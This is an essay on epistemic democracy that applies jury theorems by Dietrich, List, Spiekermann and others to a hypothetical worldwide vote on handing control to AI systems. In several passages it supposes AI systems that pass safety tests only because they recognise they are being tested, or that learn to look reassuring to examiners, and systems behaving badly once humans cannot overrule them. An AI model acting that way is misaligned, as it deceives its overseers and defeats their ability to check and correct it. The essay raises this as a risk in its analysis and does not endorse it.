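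However, independence fails because the common causes now vary from one problem to the next, as in Dietrich's example above of ninety-nine mistaken voters out of a hundred. He considers this objection more severe in one respect than his objection to the fixed-problem version, because here we know that voters are not independent, whereas in the fixed-problem version we don't know whether they are competent.

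The distinction also explains much of the disagreement between Waldron and Rawls over whether discussion before a vote destroys independence. Waldron is right that it doesn't if we hold the problem fixed, including everything said in the discussion. If the problem varies, the discussion is another common cause, and Rawls is right to worry about it. Dietrich believes that most arguments about the premises are correct under their authors' own notion of probability and wrong only under a different one.

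### What an observer can believe

So far the probabilities have described real chances, whether or not anyone knows them. But a person who reads the result of a vote has to decide how much to believe it, and his probabilities are degrees of belief. Dietrich imagines a social planner in this position, who usually knows neither the correct answer nor all the circumstances. From the planner's point of view the problem therefore varies, even if there is in fact only one.

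A voter's probability of being right now measures the planner's trust in him rather than his ability. If the planner wrongly believes that an incompetent voter is excellent, that probability will be close to one. Dietrich therefore suggests calling the competence premise a "trust" condition. It is often reasonable to trust voters, but the planner should not regard their votes as independent, because learning that many voters were wrong would make him trust the rest less. If he knew the whole problem, he could treat the votes as independent, but he would then also know the correct answer and wouldn't need the vote.

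Anyone reading the result of a vote on succession is in the same position. Suppose a reader thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and believes that the circumstances point to the correct answer with probability 0.8, whichever answer that is. He also believes that a huge electorate will vote the way the circumstances point. If "yes" wins, his probability that "yes" is correct should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Doubling the electorate should not raise it further, because the additional voters face the same circumstances.

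He did learn something from the vote, because he didn't know in advance which way the circumstances pointed. If he had known, he would already have given "yes" a probability of 0.8 and learned nothing from the result.

### How much to hold fixed

Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later generalized the choice between a fixed and a varying problem to a choice about how many facts to hold fixed. They write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that independence is plausible only if we hold many facts fixed, ideally all the common causes, while competence is plausible only if we hold few fixed, ideally none.

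Specifying more facts makes competence less plausible because a voter's overall competence is an average of his competence in each possible case, weighted by the case's probability. The average can exceed one half even if his competence is far below one half in some cases. A judge might be right in 80 per cent of all trials and still be wrong in most trials where a guilty defendant has a convincing alibi. The theorem requires voters to be competent in every group of cases that the facts pick out, and the more facts we specify, the more likely we are to isolate a group in which voters are usually wrong.

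Independence is plausible on a fixed problem, and competence is plausible on average across problems. The two premises are compatible in these forms, but the theorem no longer follows from them. As the earlier example of hard and easy questions showed, voters who are competent on average can still form an unreliable majority. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann give a version with economists, each of whom is right with probability 0.99 on an easy problem and 0.49 on an equally common difficult one. A single economist is right with an overall probability of 0.74, which is higher than the probability for a majority of 101 (about 0.71) or 10,001 (about 0.51).

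Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a tension between the premises, not a logical contradiction. The definitions allow voters to be both independent and competent given the same facts. The difficulty comes from what real decision problems are like, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a possible exception.

Suppose that many doctors vote on whether a patient has a virus. Each performs a separate test and votes according to the result, without learning the others' results. Each test is right with probability 0.6, whether or not the virus is present, and the tests err independently. The state, meaning whether the patient has the virus, is then the only common cause of the votes, so the votes are independent once the state is fixed. Every doctor is also competent in both states. The theorem therefore applies, and a majority of 10,001 doctors would be almost certain to be right.

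The premises hold in this case because each additional doctor brings new evidence, whereas an additional judge in a trial brings only another interpretation of the evidence the court already has. The example must also assume that no hidden factor affects all the tests. If something unusual about the patient's body made every test unreliable, the doctors would be in the same position as the judges.

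A vote on succession could be modelled on this example, with each voter examining an AI system alone, discussing it with nobody, and voting according to what he found. But billions of voters would be examining the same few systems, and if those systems behaved well only while being examined, almost everyone would be misled at once.

### The premises on the succession ballot

To apply Dietrich's argument here, we need to identify the common causes of people's votes. News coverage would be an obvious one, because few voters will see a safety test or read a technical report, and most will learn how AI systems behave from journalists.

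Expert theories can also influence many voters at once. Whether a future directed by AI systems could be as good as one directed by humans depends partly on whether those systems would have experiences of their own, and on what makes a future good. Few voters will work out theories of mind and value for themselves. Many will pick up a conclusion such as "a machine that processes information in the right way is conscious", or its opposite, without knowing where it came from. Such a theory could mislead voters just as a shared assumption about credit derivatives misled economists in 2007.

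Voters can also ask AI systems about succession. Millions of people might get similar answers from the same system, and systems from different companies might agree because they learned from much of the same text. Other common causes of people's votes, such as an economic boom that makes them optimistic about technology, would be unrelated to the correct answer.

Now suppose all of these are fixed. The test results in the news are reassuring, the most popular theory implies that AI systems are conscious, chatbots slightly favour "yes", and the economy is booming. An observer might then predict that each voter will choose "yes" with probability 0.7. Only private influences, such as temperament or an argument with a colleague, still vary, so it is reasonable to treat the votes as independent.

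Each voter's competence is 0.7 if "yes" is correct and 0.3 if "no" is. To know which figure applies, the observer would have to know whether the systems passed their tests because they are trustworthy or because they recognised that they were being tested, and whether the popular theory of consciousness is true. But whether succession would go well depends partly on those same facts. With billions of voters, "yes" is practically certain to win whether or not it is correct, so the observer could have predicted the result before the vote.

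If the common causes vary instead, we are considering how voters would do across many problems of this kind, with different news, theories and advice from AI systems. They might well be right more often than wrong, provided there is a suitable class of problems to count. But their votes would not be independent, since learning that most of the first million voters were wrong would lead us to expect the same of the next million.

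### Holding only some of the common causes fixed

It might seem that we could avoid the dilemma by holding enough facts fixed to make the votes independent, but not so many that voters become incompetent in some cases.

In a simplified version of the ballot, news coverage and AI systems' answers are the only common causes. Each is sound with probability 0.8 and misleading with probability 0.2, independently of the other and of which answer is correct. A voter is right with probability 0.8 if both are sound, 0.6 if only one is, and 0.2 if both are misleading.

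| Facts held fixed | Competence | Are votes independent? |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 0.712 | No |
| The state and the news | 0.76 if the news is sound, 0.52 if it is misleading | No |
| The state, the news and the AI systems' answers | 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2 | Yes |

If we fix only the state and the news, voters are competent even when the news is misleading, but their votes are still linked through the AI systems' answers. Applying the theorem despite that link would imply that a huge majority is almost certainly right even when the news is misleading. In fact, it would be right only when the AI systems' answers are sound, which has a probability of 0.8. If we also fix those answers, the votes become independent, but voters are usually wrong in one case. That case has a probability of only 0.04, but the theorem does not allow for any such case.

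The problem doesn't depend on the numbers. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that the common causes will mislead voters so badly that they are more likely to be wrong than right. A huge majority then has at least that chance of being wrong. But if some choice of facts made voters both independent and competent in every case, the theorem would imply that a huge majority had practically no chance of being wrong. So although the premises don't contradict each other, no choice of facts can satisfy both unless the common causes are certain not to mislead voters this badly.

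Competence may also fail when we fix only the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a climate panel judging whether temperatures will rise by 2.3 degrees. Such a precise prediction is unlikely to be true, so competent scientists will usually reject it, even in the rare case where it is correct. A succession ballot that named one AI system, a date and a detailed set of terms could have the same effect. Sensible voters might reject almost every such proposal and be right nearly every time, but they would also tend to reject the rare good one.

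### Whether it matters that nobody knows

A defender of majorities could reply that Dietrich's objection to the fixed-problem version concerns only what we know. If voters are competent on the succession problem, and their votes are independent once we fix the common causes, a large majority will almost certainly be right, even if nobody can prove that the voters are competent.

This is a good reply for someone who only wants the world to choose correctly, since they can hope that the evidence is sound. But someone who wants to treat the majority as evidence needs a reason to think that the voters are competent. If they already know that the circumstances favour "yes", any such reason is also a reason to think that "yes" is correct, and they could use it without counting votes. Opponents of succession could accept the count and say that the voters had been misled, and the count would not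 show that the opponents were wrong.

In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann answer the related complaint that nobody knows voters' exact competence. They say we don't need exact figures, because the premises only require certain inequalities to hold. This is a fair answer for voters' average competence, since we may have good reason to believe that people are right more often than wrong without knowing how much more often. It doesn't help with a fixed problem, where the inequality itself is in doubt. The observer who predicts that 70 per cent will vote "yes" knows voters' competence fairly precisely in one sense, since it must be either 0.7 or 0.3, but he can't tell whether it is above or below one half.

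Still, knowledge is a high standard, and people can have good grounds for trusting evidence without being certain of it. Suppose that rival companies, hostile governments and independent scientists had all checked the main safety tests and found nothing wrong. An observer might then give a probability of 0.9 that the shared evidence pointed the right way. Dietrich's argument doesn't make that unreasonable, and an observer who didn't know which way the evidence pointed could learn it from a "yes" vote. But the argument does rule out moving from 0.9 to near certainty just because billions of people voted. Dietrich still finds it plausible that groups do better than individuals or smaller groups, and he proposes finding a theorem with premises we can justify.

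He also mentions that the stronger conclusion could be rescued by changing what "correct" means. A decision could count as correct if all the available information supports it, even if it turns out to be false. On this reading, a court that acquits a guilty man for lack of evidence has decided correctly, and a very large group might become almost infallible if voting succeeds in combining information spread among its members. On the succession ballot, "yes" would be correct if everything people knew at the time supported it. Voters could then reach the correct answer from misleading evidence, and the future might still be worse than the one humans would have made.

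## The view that a majority is only as reliable as its shared evidence

If voters share evidence that may be misleading, we can't use Condorcet's theorem to work out how reliable their majority is. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as voters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches but never exceeds the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

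### Evidence between the state and the votes

Dietrich and List model a jury whose members all hear the same witnesses in the same courtroom. Additional jurors bring no new evidence, unlike the doctors who each run a separate test. Dietrich and List think many committees and expert panels are in the same position. Most legal systems even require jurors to rely on the same evidence, by forbidding them to use anything they learned elsewhere.

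In the model, the state affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. "Evidence" means everything relevant to the question that reaches the voters, including testimony, the defendant's manner and the jurors' own discussion. A juror may miss some of this shared evidence but can't use any other. Jurors disagree because they interpret the evidence differently. For example, one may take the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt.

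Once we know the shared evidence, the votes are independent of one another, and we can learn nothing more from them about the correct answer, because they depend on it only through that evidence.

This model can apply to AI succession even though the state concerns the future, which can't have caused what people read today. Dietrich and List consider a similar case, in which a defendant bought a gun two days before the crime. The purchase is evidence of guilt, although the crime didn't cause it. Their results still hold if the evidence influences the state, or if something else influences both, as the choices of AI companies might.

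### Competence as good interpretation

Dietrich and List define competence as the probability that a voter interprets the evidence as an ideal observer would. This observer doesn't know the state but uses the evidence as well as possible, and his vote is the *ideal interpretation*. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and that person has no alibi, the ideal observer may vote to convict. He would then be wrong, and the evidence misleading in the sense used here.

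The competence premise is that, whatever the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to vote as the ideal observer would. The probability may vary by case, so it might be 0.95 when the evidence of innocence is overwhelming and 0.55 when the evidence is confusing. A juror who convicts the innocent person because of the hair still counts as competent, because he interpreted the evidence as the ideal observer did.

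This premise is easier to defend than competence on a fixed problem, where misleading evidence could make the most careful jurors the least competent. But it is still demanding, because it rules out evidence that most people would misinterpret, such as a counterintuitive statistical result. It can also fail if something unrelated to the evidence, like an economic boom, sways most voters in the same direction.

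### How the votes are distributed

Suppose "yes" is correct on the succession ballot, and let *a* be the probability that the evidence then supports "yes". For simplicity, suppose also that each of *n* voters matches the ideal interpretation with the same probability *p*, whatever the evidence is. The probability that exactly *v* of them match it is

*B*(*v*) = *C*(*n*, *v*) *p*ᵛ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵛ,

where *C*(*n*, *v*) is the number of ways to choose *v* voters out of *n*. The probability of exactly *v* "yes" votes is then

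*a* × *B*(*v*) + (1 − *a*) × *B*(*n* − *v*).

If the evidence is sound, the voters who interpret it well vote "yes", so the *v* "yes" votes come from them. If it is misleading, those voters vote "no", and the *v* "yes" votes come from people who misinterpreted it. When "no" is correct, the same reasoning applies with *b*, the probability that the evidence supports "no" in that case.

With a million voters, a *p* of 0.6 and an *a* of 0.8, there is a 0.8 probability of about 600,000 "yes" votes and a 0.2 probability of about 400,000. There is almost no chance of a result midway between the two. Adding voters brings the "yes" share closer to either 60 or 40 per cent, but doesn't change the probability of each outcome.

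The probability that the majority is right is shown here for groups of different sizes, again with a *p* of 0.6:

| Number of voters | Evidence never misleading | Evidence misleading one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.80 |

In the last column, the correlation between any two voters' being right is only about 0.026, yet even a practically unlimited electorate has a one in five chance of getting the answer wrong.

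The general result holds even if *p* varies with the evidence. Given any fixed body of evidence, the votes are independent and each voter is more likely than not to match the ideal interpretation. By the law of large numbers, the majority of a very large group will almost certainly match it. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the ideal observer's, which is the probability that the evidence is not misleading. That probability is *a* if "yes" is correct and *b* if "no" is correct.

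A large vote therefore removes errors of interpretation but not errors in the evidence. If some people read too much into a reassuring safety test and others too little, a large majority will probably judge it about as well as anyone could. But if the test was flawed in a way nobody could have detected, adding more voters won't help.

### What even a unanimous vote can establish

Limiting accuracy is the probability of a correct result given the state. Someone who reads the result of a vote needs the reverse, the probability that "yes" is correct given that "yes" won. By Bayes's theorem, which describes how evidence should change a probability, the odds on "yes" after the vote are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

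probability of the result if "yes" is correct ÷ probability of the result if "no" is correct.

In a very large electorate, "yes" wins almost exactly when the evidence supports it. That happens with probability *a* if "yes" is correct and with probability 1 − *b* if "no" is. The vote can therefore multiply the odds by at most

*a* / (1 − *b*).

If the evidence is misleading 20 per cent of the time under either answer, this is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Someone who began with even odds ends with odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Someone who began with a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, ends with odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. That person should still think "no" more likely to be correct, even if every living person voted "yes".

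A small group can almost reach this limit. Under Condorcet's theorem, a unanimous vote by twelve jurors, each with a competence of 0.6, would raise the probability that their answer is right from 0.5 to 0.992. If the jurors share evidence that misleads one time in five, the vote would raise it only to 0.795, and adding more jurors who agree could raise it by at most another half a percentage point.

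A lopsided result needn't be stronger evidence than a close one either. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, observe that under the standard theorem a 60–40 result implies an average competence of either 0.6 or 0.4, but doesn't show which. In Dietrich and List's model, voters interpret the evidence correctly more often than not, so a 60–40 result for "yes" means the evidence supports "yes" and 60 per cent of people interpreted it correctly. The evidence could still be misleading. If voters' competence is the same for all evidence, such a result in a huge electorate raises the probability of "yes" as much as unanimity would.

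The size of the majority can matter if some evidence is easier to interpret than other evidence. A landslide then suggests that the evidence was clear, and perhaps clear evidence misleads less often. But even very clear evidence can mislead, as when someone confesses to a crime they didn't commit.

Dietrich and List apply their result to the rule that a court should convict only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose that means the probability of guilt must be above 0.95. If that probability is 0.95 or less even when the evidence, ideally interpreted, points to guilt, then no jury vote can justify a conviction, not even a unanimous vote by ten million jurors.

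A "yes" to succession would be harder to reverse than a conviction, because humans might no longer have the power to reverse it. If it went badly, the loss could also last for as long as there was anyone to suffer it. That is a reason to ask for at least as much certainty as a criminal court does, and probably a good deal more. The table gives the highest probability that a "yes" vote of any size can justify:

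| How often the evidence misleads, under either answer | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 5 per cent | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 1 per cent | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Someone who starts at even odds can reach a probability of 0.99 only if the evidence misleads at most once in a hundred cases. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 needs evidence that misleads about a tenth as often. Few people would claim that the news, expert opinion and test results that inform views about AI are that reliable.

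The two ways of being misled don't matter equally, though. A "yes" vote is limited most by 1 − *b*, the chance that the evidence looks reassuring when succession would go badly. Suppose AI systems that would govern well look reassuring 95 per cent of the time, and those that would govern badly look reassuring 60 per cent of the time, because they have learned what their examiners want to see. The vote then multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by only about 1.6, which raises a probability of 0.5 to about 0.61. If the evidence instead supported "yes" in only half the cases where "yes" was correct, but in just one in two hundred where it wasn't, the vote would multiply the odds by 100.

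### The best responder

Journalists, politicians and chatbots interpret the evidence before it reaches most voters, and their interpretations are also common causes of people's votes. In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) adapt the jury theorem to this wider set of influences. In the chapter *Independence Revisited*, they consider votes that are independent given the available evidence, given all the common causes, or given the whole situation in which people decide.

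Holding the evidence fixed makes votes independent only if the voters share no other influence. Suppose they all heard the same commentator explain the evidence. Their votes are still linked, because if many of them misinterpret it, the commentator probably did too. We therefore have to hold the commentator's interpretation fixed as well.

Goodin and Spiekermann therefore replace the ideal observer of the evidence with a *best responder*, an imaginary voter who responds to the whole decision situation as well as anyone could. They assume that votes are independent once that situation is fixed, and that each voter is more likely than not to vote as the best responder would. As the number of voters grows, the majority's probability of being right then approaches the best responder's, a result they call the Best Responder Corollary.

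The best responder may be less reliable than someone who could examine the evidence directly. Suppose the evidence points to the correct answer with probability 0.9, but voters know it only through a commentator, who correctly reports which answer it supports with probability 0.8, whether or not the evidence is misleading. He gives the correct answer if he reports sound evidence correctly (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or misleading evidence incorrectly (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so he is right with probability 0.74. If the two answers were initially equally likely, the best responder can only follow him, and a huge electorate that does the same is right with probability 0.74.

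The best responder would also allow for a source's interests. If a company stood to profit from succession, he would give less weight to its chatbot's endorsement of it. Voters who simply believed the chatbot might disagree with him more often than not, and in that case the corollary would give no assurance about their majority. The corollary works best when voters know how far to trust their sources, even if they can't check them.

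### If "correct" means "justified"

Defenders of large majorities have a good reply to this. In Dietrich and List's model, the majority of a very large group almost certainly matches the ideal interpretation of the evidence. If we count that interpretation as correct because the available evidence justifies it, the majority is almost certainly correct too.

Dietrich mentions this change in the meaning of "correct" at the end of his critique. He notes that some earlier writers on the theorem, including Ladha, seem to have understood the word that way.

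This reading removes the tension between independence and competence, because both can hold given the same facts. Once the evidence is fixed, votes are independent if nothing else links them, and each voter is more likely than not to reach the answer the evidence justifies, even when it is misleading. A juror who watches the security film and convicts the murderer's innocent double has voted correctly in this sense, because the film justified the conviction.

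The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible exception to that tension, illustrated earlier by doctors who each run a separate test. In this case, "correct" still means true, and every new voter brings new evidence. According to the encyclopedia, this might be roughly realistic where people can produce information by experiment, but not in politics, where the knowable facts are limited. Voters do have some evidence of their own about AI, since a nurse and an accountant may use it for different work. But their experience mostly concerns how well AI systems work under human supervision. Even if that experience were favourable in every hospital and office, it might not show how those systems would behave once nobody could overrule them.

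For some questions, the justified answer and the true one might coincide. When mathematicians vote on a conjecture, logic already determines whether it is true, although they may fail to see it. On other questions, all the evidence people have may leave the truth open, and according to the encyclopedia, they may never learn it. Succession could easily be one of these questions, because if it happened, nobody would see the future that humans would have made instead.

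We usually accept a justified but false verdict from a court. Judges who convict on strong evidence have done their job, even if new evidence later clears the prisoner. Similarly, voters can't use evidence that doesn't exist, so if humanity chose succession after weighing everything it knew, it might not deserve blame for a bad outcome.

But that defence would be of little use to the people living with the outcome. We treated a majority as evidence to find out whether succession would go well, not whether voters had been reasonable. Many philosophical defences of democracy also rest on the claim, as Siscoe explains in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection*, that democracies are better at identifying laws and policies that are truly just or serve the common good. Someone who redefines "correct" as "justified" still has to show that justified decisions tend to produce such laws and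 policies.

Courts can also release a wrongly convicted prisoner and pay compensation. This limits the harm without undoing it, and is part of why we tolerate convictions that fall short of certainty. AI systems that had taken over might let humans reverse the decision, but we could not count on that if the evidence about those systems was misleading.

The reply also depends on how much support an answer needs before it counts as justified. If the evidence makes "yes" 51 per cent likely to be right, "yes" is the better supported answer. A billion competent voters will almost certainly choose it, but their choice will still have a 49 per cent chance of ruining the future.

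A stricter standard avoids this. Dietrich and List allow the ideal observer to vote "guilty" only if the probability of guilt exceeds a chosen threshold. On the succession ballot, the threshold could depend on the stakes. If wrongly choosing "yes" were 99 times as bad as wrongly choosing "no", then "yes" would be justified only at a probability above 0.99.

Suppose the evidence can be strongly favourable, mildly favourable or unfavourable to succession, with these probabilities:

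| | Strongly favourable | Mildly favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is correct | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "No" is correct | 0.003 | 0.197 | 0.8 |

An electorate that votes "yes" on any favourable evidence is in the position described above. Its evidence misleads 20 per cent of the time, so a "yes" vote raises the probability that "yes" is correct from 0.5 to 0.80. If the electorate votes "yes" only on strongly favourable evidence, a "yes" vote raises that probability from 0.5 to just over 0.99, but the electorate votes "no" 70 per cent of the time when "yes" is correct.

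That may be acceptable if a wrong "no" only delays succession until people can vote again on better evidence. It would be harder to accept if waiting itself did lasting harm. The stricter standard is also harder for voters to apply. They would have to tell evidence that makes "yes" 99 per cent likely to be right from evidence that makes it 90 per cent likely, and more of them would have to get this right than wrong. People who can tell fairly well which side has the better case may be much worse at judging whether that case is strong enough for a decision they can't take back.

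## The view that both premises should be replaced

If "correct" means "justified", independence and competence are compatible, but we can no longer use a majority vote to find out whether succession would go well. Dietrich and Spiekermann keep the ordinary meaning of "correct" and change the premises instead. Like Condorcet's theorem, their New Jury Theorem implies that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but under theirs even an unlimited electorate can be wrong.

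The first replacement premise, *New Independence*, is that votes are independent once we fix the whole decision problem, meaning the state and all the common causes. The second, *New Competence*, is that voters are competent more often than not, in a sense defined below, across the problems they might face, and that they are all equally competent on any one problem.

### What has to be fixed

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann derive the first premise from assumptions about causes. They draw influences as a network of arrows and link the arrows to probabilities with one standard rule, the Parental Markov Condition. Once we know a thing's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. If no vote influences another, it follows that votes are independent in these circumstances:

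| What we hold fixed | When votes are independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | If they have no common causes |
| The state | If the state is their only common cause |
| All the common causes | Always |
| All the common causes and the state | Unless the votes, or private influences on different voters, help to bring about the state |

Fixing only the common causes always makes votes independent, but a jury theorem is about voters being right, and independent votes need not be independently right. Suppose two people vote by tossing fair coins, and "yes" is correct exactly when both vote "yes", as it might be for a scheme that works only if everyone backs it. Each is right with probability 3/4, so if they were independently right, both would be right with probability 9/16. But both are right only when they agree, which has probability 1/2. Fixing the state as well usually prevents this, because being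 right then just means voting a particular way. It doesn't help in the coin example, because the votes determine the state.

A secret ballot held on a single day would meet the requirement that no vote influences another. But a ballot of eight billion people might take weeks, and if officials published early counts, later voters could follow earlier ones. Those votes would not be independent even if the news and the experts' theories were held constant.

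New Independence also makes it easier to explain the value of listening to experts. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011), in a talk on *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, point out that theories of individual knowledge advise people to form opinions that correlate with those of experts, while theories of group knowledge advise them to form opinions independently. If the decision problem includes what the experts say, voters' opinions can correlate with the experts' without violating New Independence. The remaining question is whether the experts make voters more competent.

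### Why average competence is not enough

The old competence premise is plausible when we average over many problems, so it might seem that we could keep it and change only the independence premise. The economists from Dietrich and Spiekermann's earlier example show why we can't. Each is right with probability 0.99 on easy problems and 0.49 on equally common difficult ones, and their majority performs like this:

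| Number of economists | Right on easy problems | Right on difficult problems | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 10,001 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Three economists do very slightly better than one, but after that every addition makes the group worse.

On easy problems 99 per cent of the economists vote correctly, but a majority needs only a little over half, so most of their skill is wasted. On difficult problems they fall one percentage point short of half. That hardly matters for a single economist, but the majority of a large group will almost always be wrong. An average reflects how far the voters are above or below one half, whereas the result of a large vote depends only on which side they are on.

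Requiring competence in each state separately doesn't help. Unless difficulty is closely tied to which answer is correct, these economists are right more often than wrong both when a recession is coming and when one isn't.

### Tendency to competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore make an assumption about how often competence takes each value. *Tendency to competence* is the premise that, for every amount *e* above zero,

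probability that competence is ½ + *e* ≥ probability that competence is ½ − *e*.

Voters must have a competence of 0.51 at least as often as 0.49, 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and so on. If competence varies continuously, the same comparison applies to probability densities. The economists fail this test because their competence is 0.49 half the time and never 0.51.

Call a problem easy if voters' competence on it exceeds one half, difficult if it is below one half, and neutral if it is exactly one half. The New Jury Theorem states that, given both premises, the probability of a correct majority never falls as an odd-numbered group grows, and that it approaches

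probability of an easy problem + ½ × probability of a neutral problem.

The limit comes from the law of large numbers. On any one problem the votes are independent, so in a very large group the share of right votes settles close to the voters' competence on that problem. The majority is then almost certainly right on an easy problem and almost certainly wrong on a difficult one, and on a neutral problem it has an even chance of being right. Averaging over problems gives the formula. If 80 per cent of a panel's problems are easy and 20 per cent are difficult, its accuracy approaches 0.8 as the panel grows.

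To see why accuracy grows, consider what happens when two voters join a group of *n*. On a problem where competence is *p*, the probability of a correct majority changes by

(2*p* − 1) × *C*(*n*, (*n* + 1)/2) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ².

Replacing competence *p* with 1 − *p* changes only the sign of the effect that adding voters has on accuracy. Going from one voter to three, for example, adds 0.048 to accuracy when competence is 0.6 and subtracts 0.048 when it is 0.4. Since 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4, the gains at least make up for the losses. The same is true of every other pair *p* and 1 − *p*, so adding voters can't lower accuracy overall.

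In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, competence is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities of 10, 20, 35, 20, 10 and 5 per cent respectively. A single voter is right with probability 0.57, the majority in a group of three with probability 0.587, and the majority in a group of 101 with probability 0.647. As the group grows, the majority's probability of being right approaches 0.65.

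The limit follows from independence and equal competence, without the tendency. It means that a huge majority is right about as often as voters are competent, so anyone who wants to know how reliable a majority is must find out separately how many problems are easy. The tendency is needed only for the claim that larger groups do better, and they may still do badly. In a variant of the theorem, that claim holds however common the problems are on which everybody is certain to be wrong, since groups of every size get them wrong. If 60 per cent of problems are like that and each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right on the rest, accuracy rises from 0.24 for one voter to a limit of 0.4 as the group grows.

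Still, these premises are easier to accept than those of Dietrich and List, who assume that voters interpret any evidence well more often than not. In the New Jury Theorem, a problem can be difficult because the evidence misleads, because most people misread sound evidence, or because an economic boom has made everyone optimistic.

### Interchangeable voters

Krishna Ladha had relaxed independence in another way in 1993, with a premise that doesn't mention common causes. He assumed that voters are *interchangeable*, meaning that the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many are right, not on who casts them. If three voters are interchangeable, the first is as likely as the third to be the only one who is right. This could describe the view of an observer who knows too little about individual voters to have a reason to treat any of them differently.

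In a theorem published in 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if voters remain interchangeable however many we add, their votes behave as if someone had picked a coin at random from a collection of differently weighted coins and tossed it once for each voter. Given the coin's weight, the votes are independent and equally likely to be right. The weight is the share of right votes in an unlimited electorate, so it has a meaning even if we never identify what the voters have in common.

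Ladha concluded that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if the distribution of the unknown weight is symmetric with a single peak and an average above one half, lies entirely above one half, or is a beta distribution with an average above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that all three kinds of distribution tend to exceed one half, so they can treat the weight as the decision problem and apply their own theorem. Their result holds for any distribution with this tendency and for every increase in group size. They also correct Ladha on a detail, since a majority can't be strictly better than one voter if every voter is always right.

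Beta distributions are a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and becomes more concentrated as *a* and *b* grow. If competence follows this distribution, the correlation between two votes is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

With Beta(6,4), average competence is 0.6 and the correlation is 1/11. A competence of 0.6 is 2.25 times as likely as one of 0.4, and every other such comparison also favours the higher value, so the tendency holds. The limiting accuracy is the probability that competence exceeds one half. There is a neat way to work this out, because the sixth smallest of nine random numbers between 0 and 1 has a Beta(6,4) distribution. It exceeds one half if at most five of the nine numbers fall below one half, which is as likely as getting at most five heads in nine tosses of a fair coin:

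(1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 + 126)/512 = 382/512, or about 0.75.

Beta(60,40) has the same average, but its correlation is only about 0.01.

| Number of voters | Beta(6,4) | Beta(60,40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 0.98 |

At this level of competence, a correlation of 1/11 is too high for Ladha's earlier bound to guarantee anything, but the majority is still clearly better than one voter. The guarantee now comes from our assumption about the shape of the distribution.

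Beta(6,4) also describes the earlier urn model of contagion, which starts with six white balls and four black ones. Every pattern of votes has exactly the same probability under the urn model as under the randomly chosen coin, so an observer who sees only who was right can't tell whether voters influenced one another or their votes had a common cause. That makes Ladha's approach flexible, but it doesn't show what to change to help voters do better, which is Dietrich and Spiekermann's main complaint about earlier work on dependent votes.

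The two distributions differ in how sure we are about voters' competence. Suppose an observer first thinks every level of competence on a problem is equally likely. He would arrive at Beta(6,4) after learning that five of eight voters had been right about it, and at Beta(60,40) after learning that 59 of 98 had. Before a vote on AI succession, he could not learn that a voter was right without also learning the right answer.

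### The theorem and the succession ballot

To apply the New Jury Theorem to the ballot, an observer has to consider what news, theories and advice from AI systems people might have when they vote, and how competent they would be in each case. Suppose he settles on these invented figures, whichever answer is correct:

| Circumstances | Voters' competence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sound evidence that is easy to follow | 0.70 | 0.35 |
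| Sound evidence that is hard to follow | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Evidence that favours neither answer | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A false theory that is fairly popular | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| The same mistake in most sources | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Competence here tends to exceed one half, since a competence of 0.7 is more likely than 0.3, and 0.55 is more likely than 0.45. A single voter has about a 0.55 probability of being right, and the majority's probability of being right approaches 0.65 as the number of voters grows. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a "yes" victory in a very large electorate would raise the probability that "yes" is correct from 0.5 to about 0.65.

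A larger electorate is more likely to be right, consistent with the theorem, but only slightly. The majority in a group of 101 voters would be right with probability 0.64. With 1,001 voters, the probability would be within a hundredth of a percentage point of its limit, so the remaining billions of voters would add almost nothing.

It matters that the observer's figures are the same whichever answer is correct. The technology enthusiasts in the first example of dependent votes said "yes" with probability 0.9 whatever the truth was, and "yes" had an 80 per cent chance of being correct. They satisfy both new premises, because their votes are independent once the state is fixed, and their competence is 0.9 in 80 per cent of cases and 0.1 in the rest. The New Jury Theorem correctly gives their majority a limiting accuracy of 0.8, but a "yes" from them is no evidence that "yes" is correct, since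 they are just as likely to say it when it is wrong.

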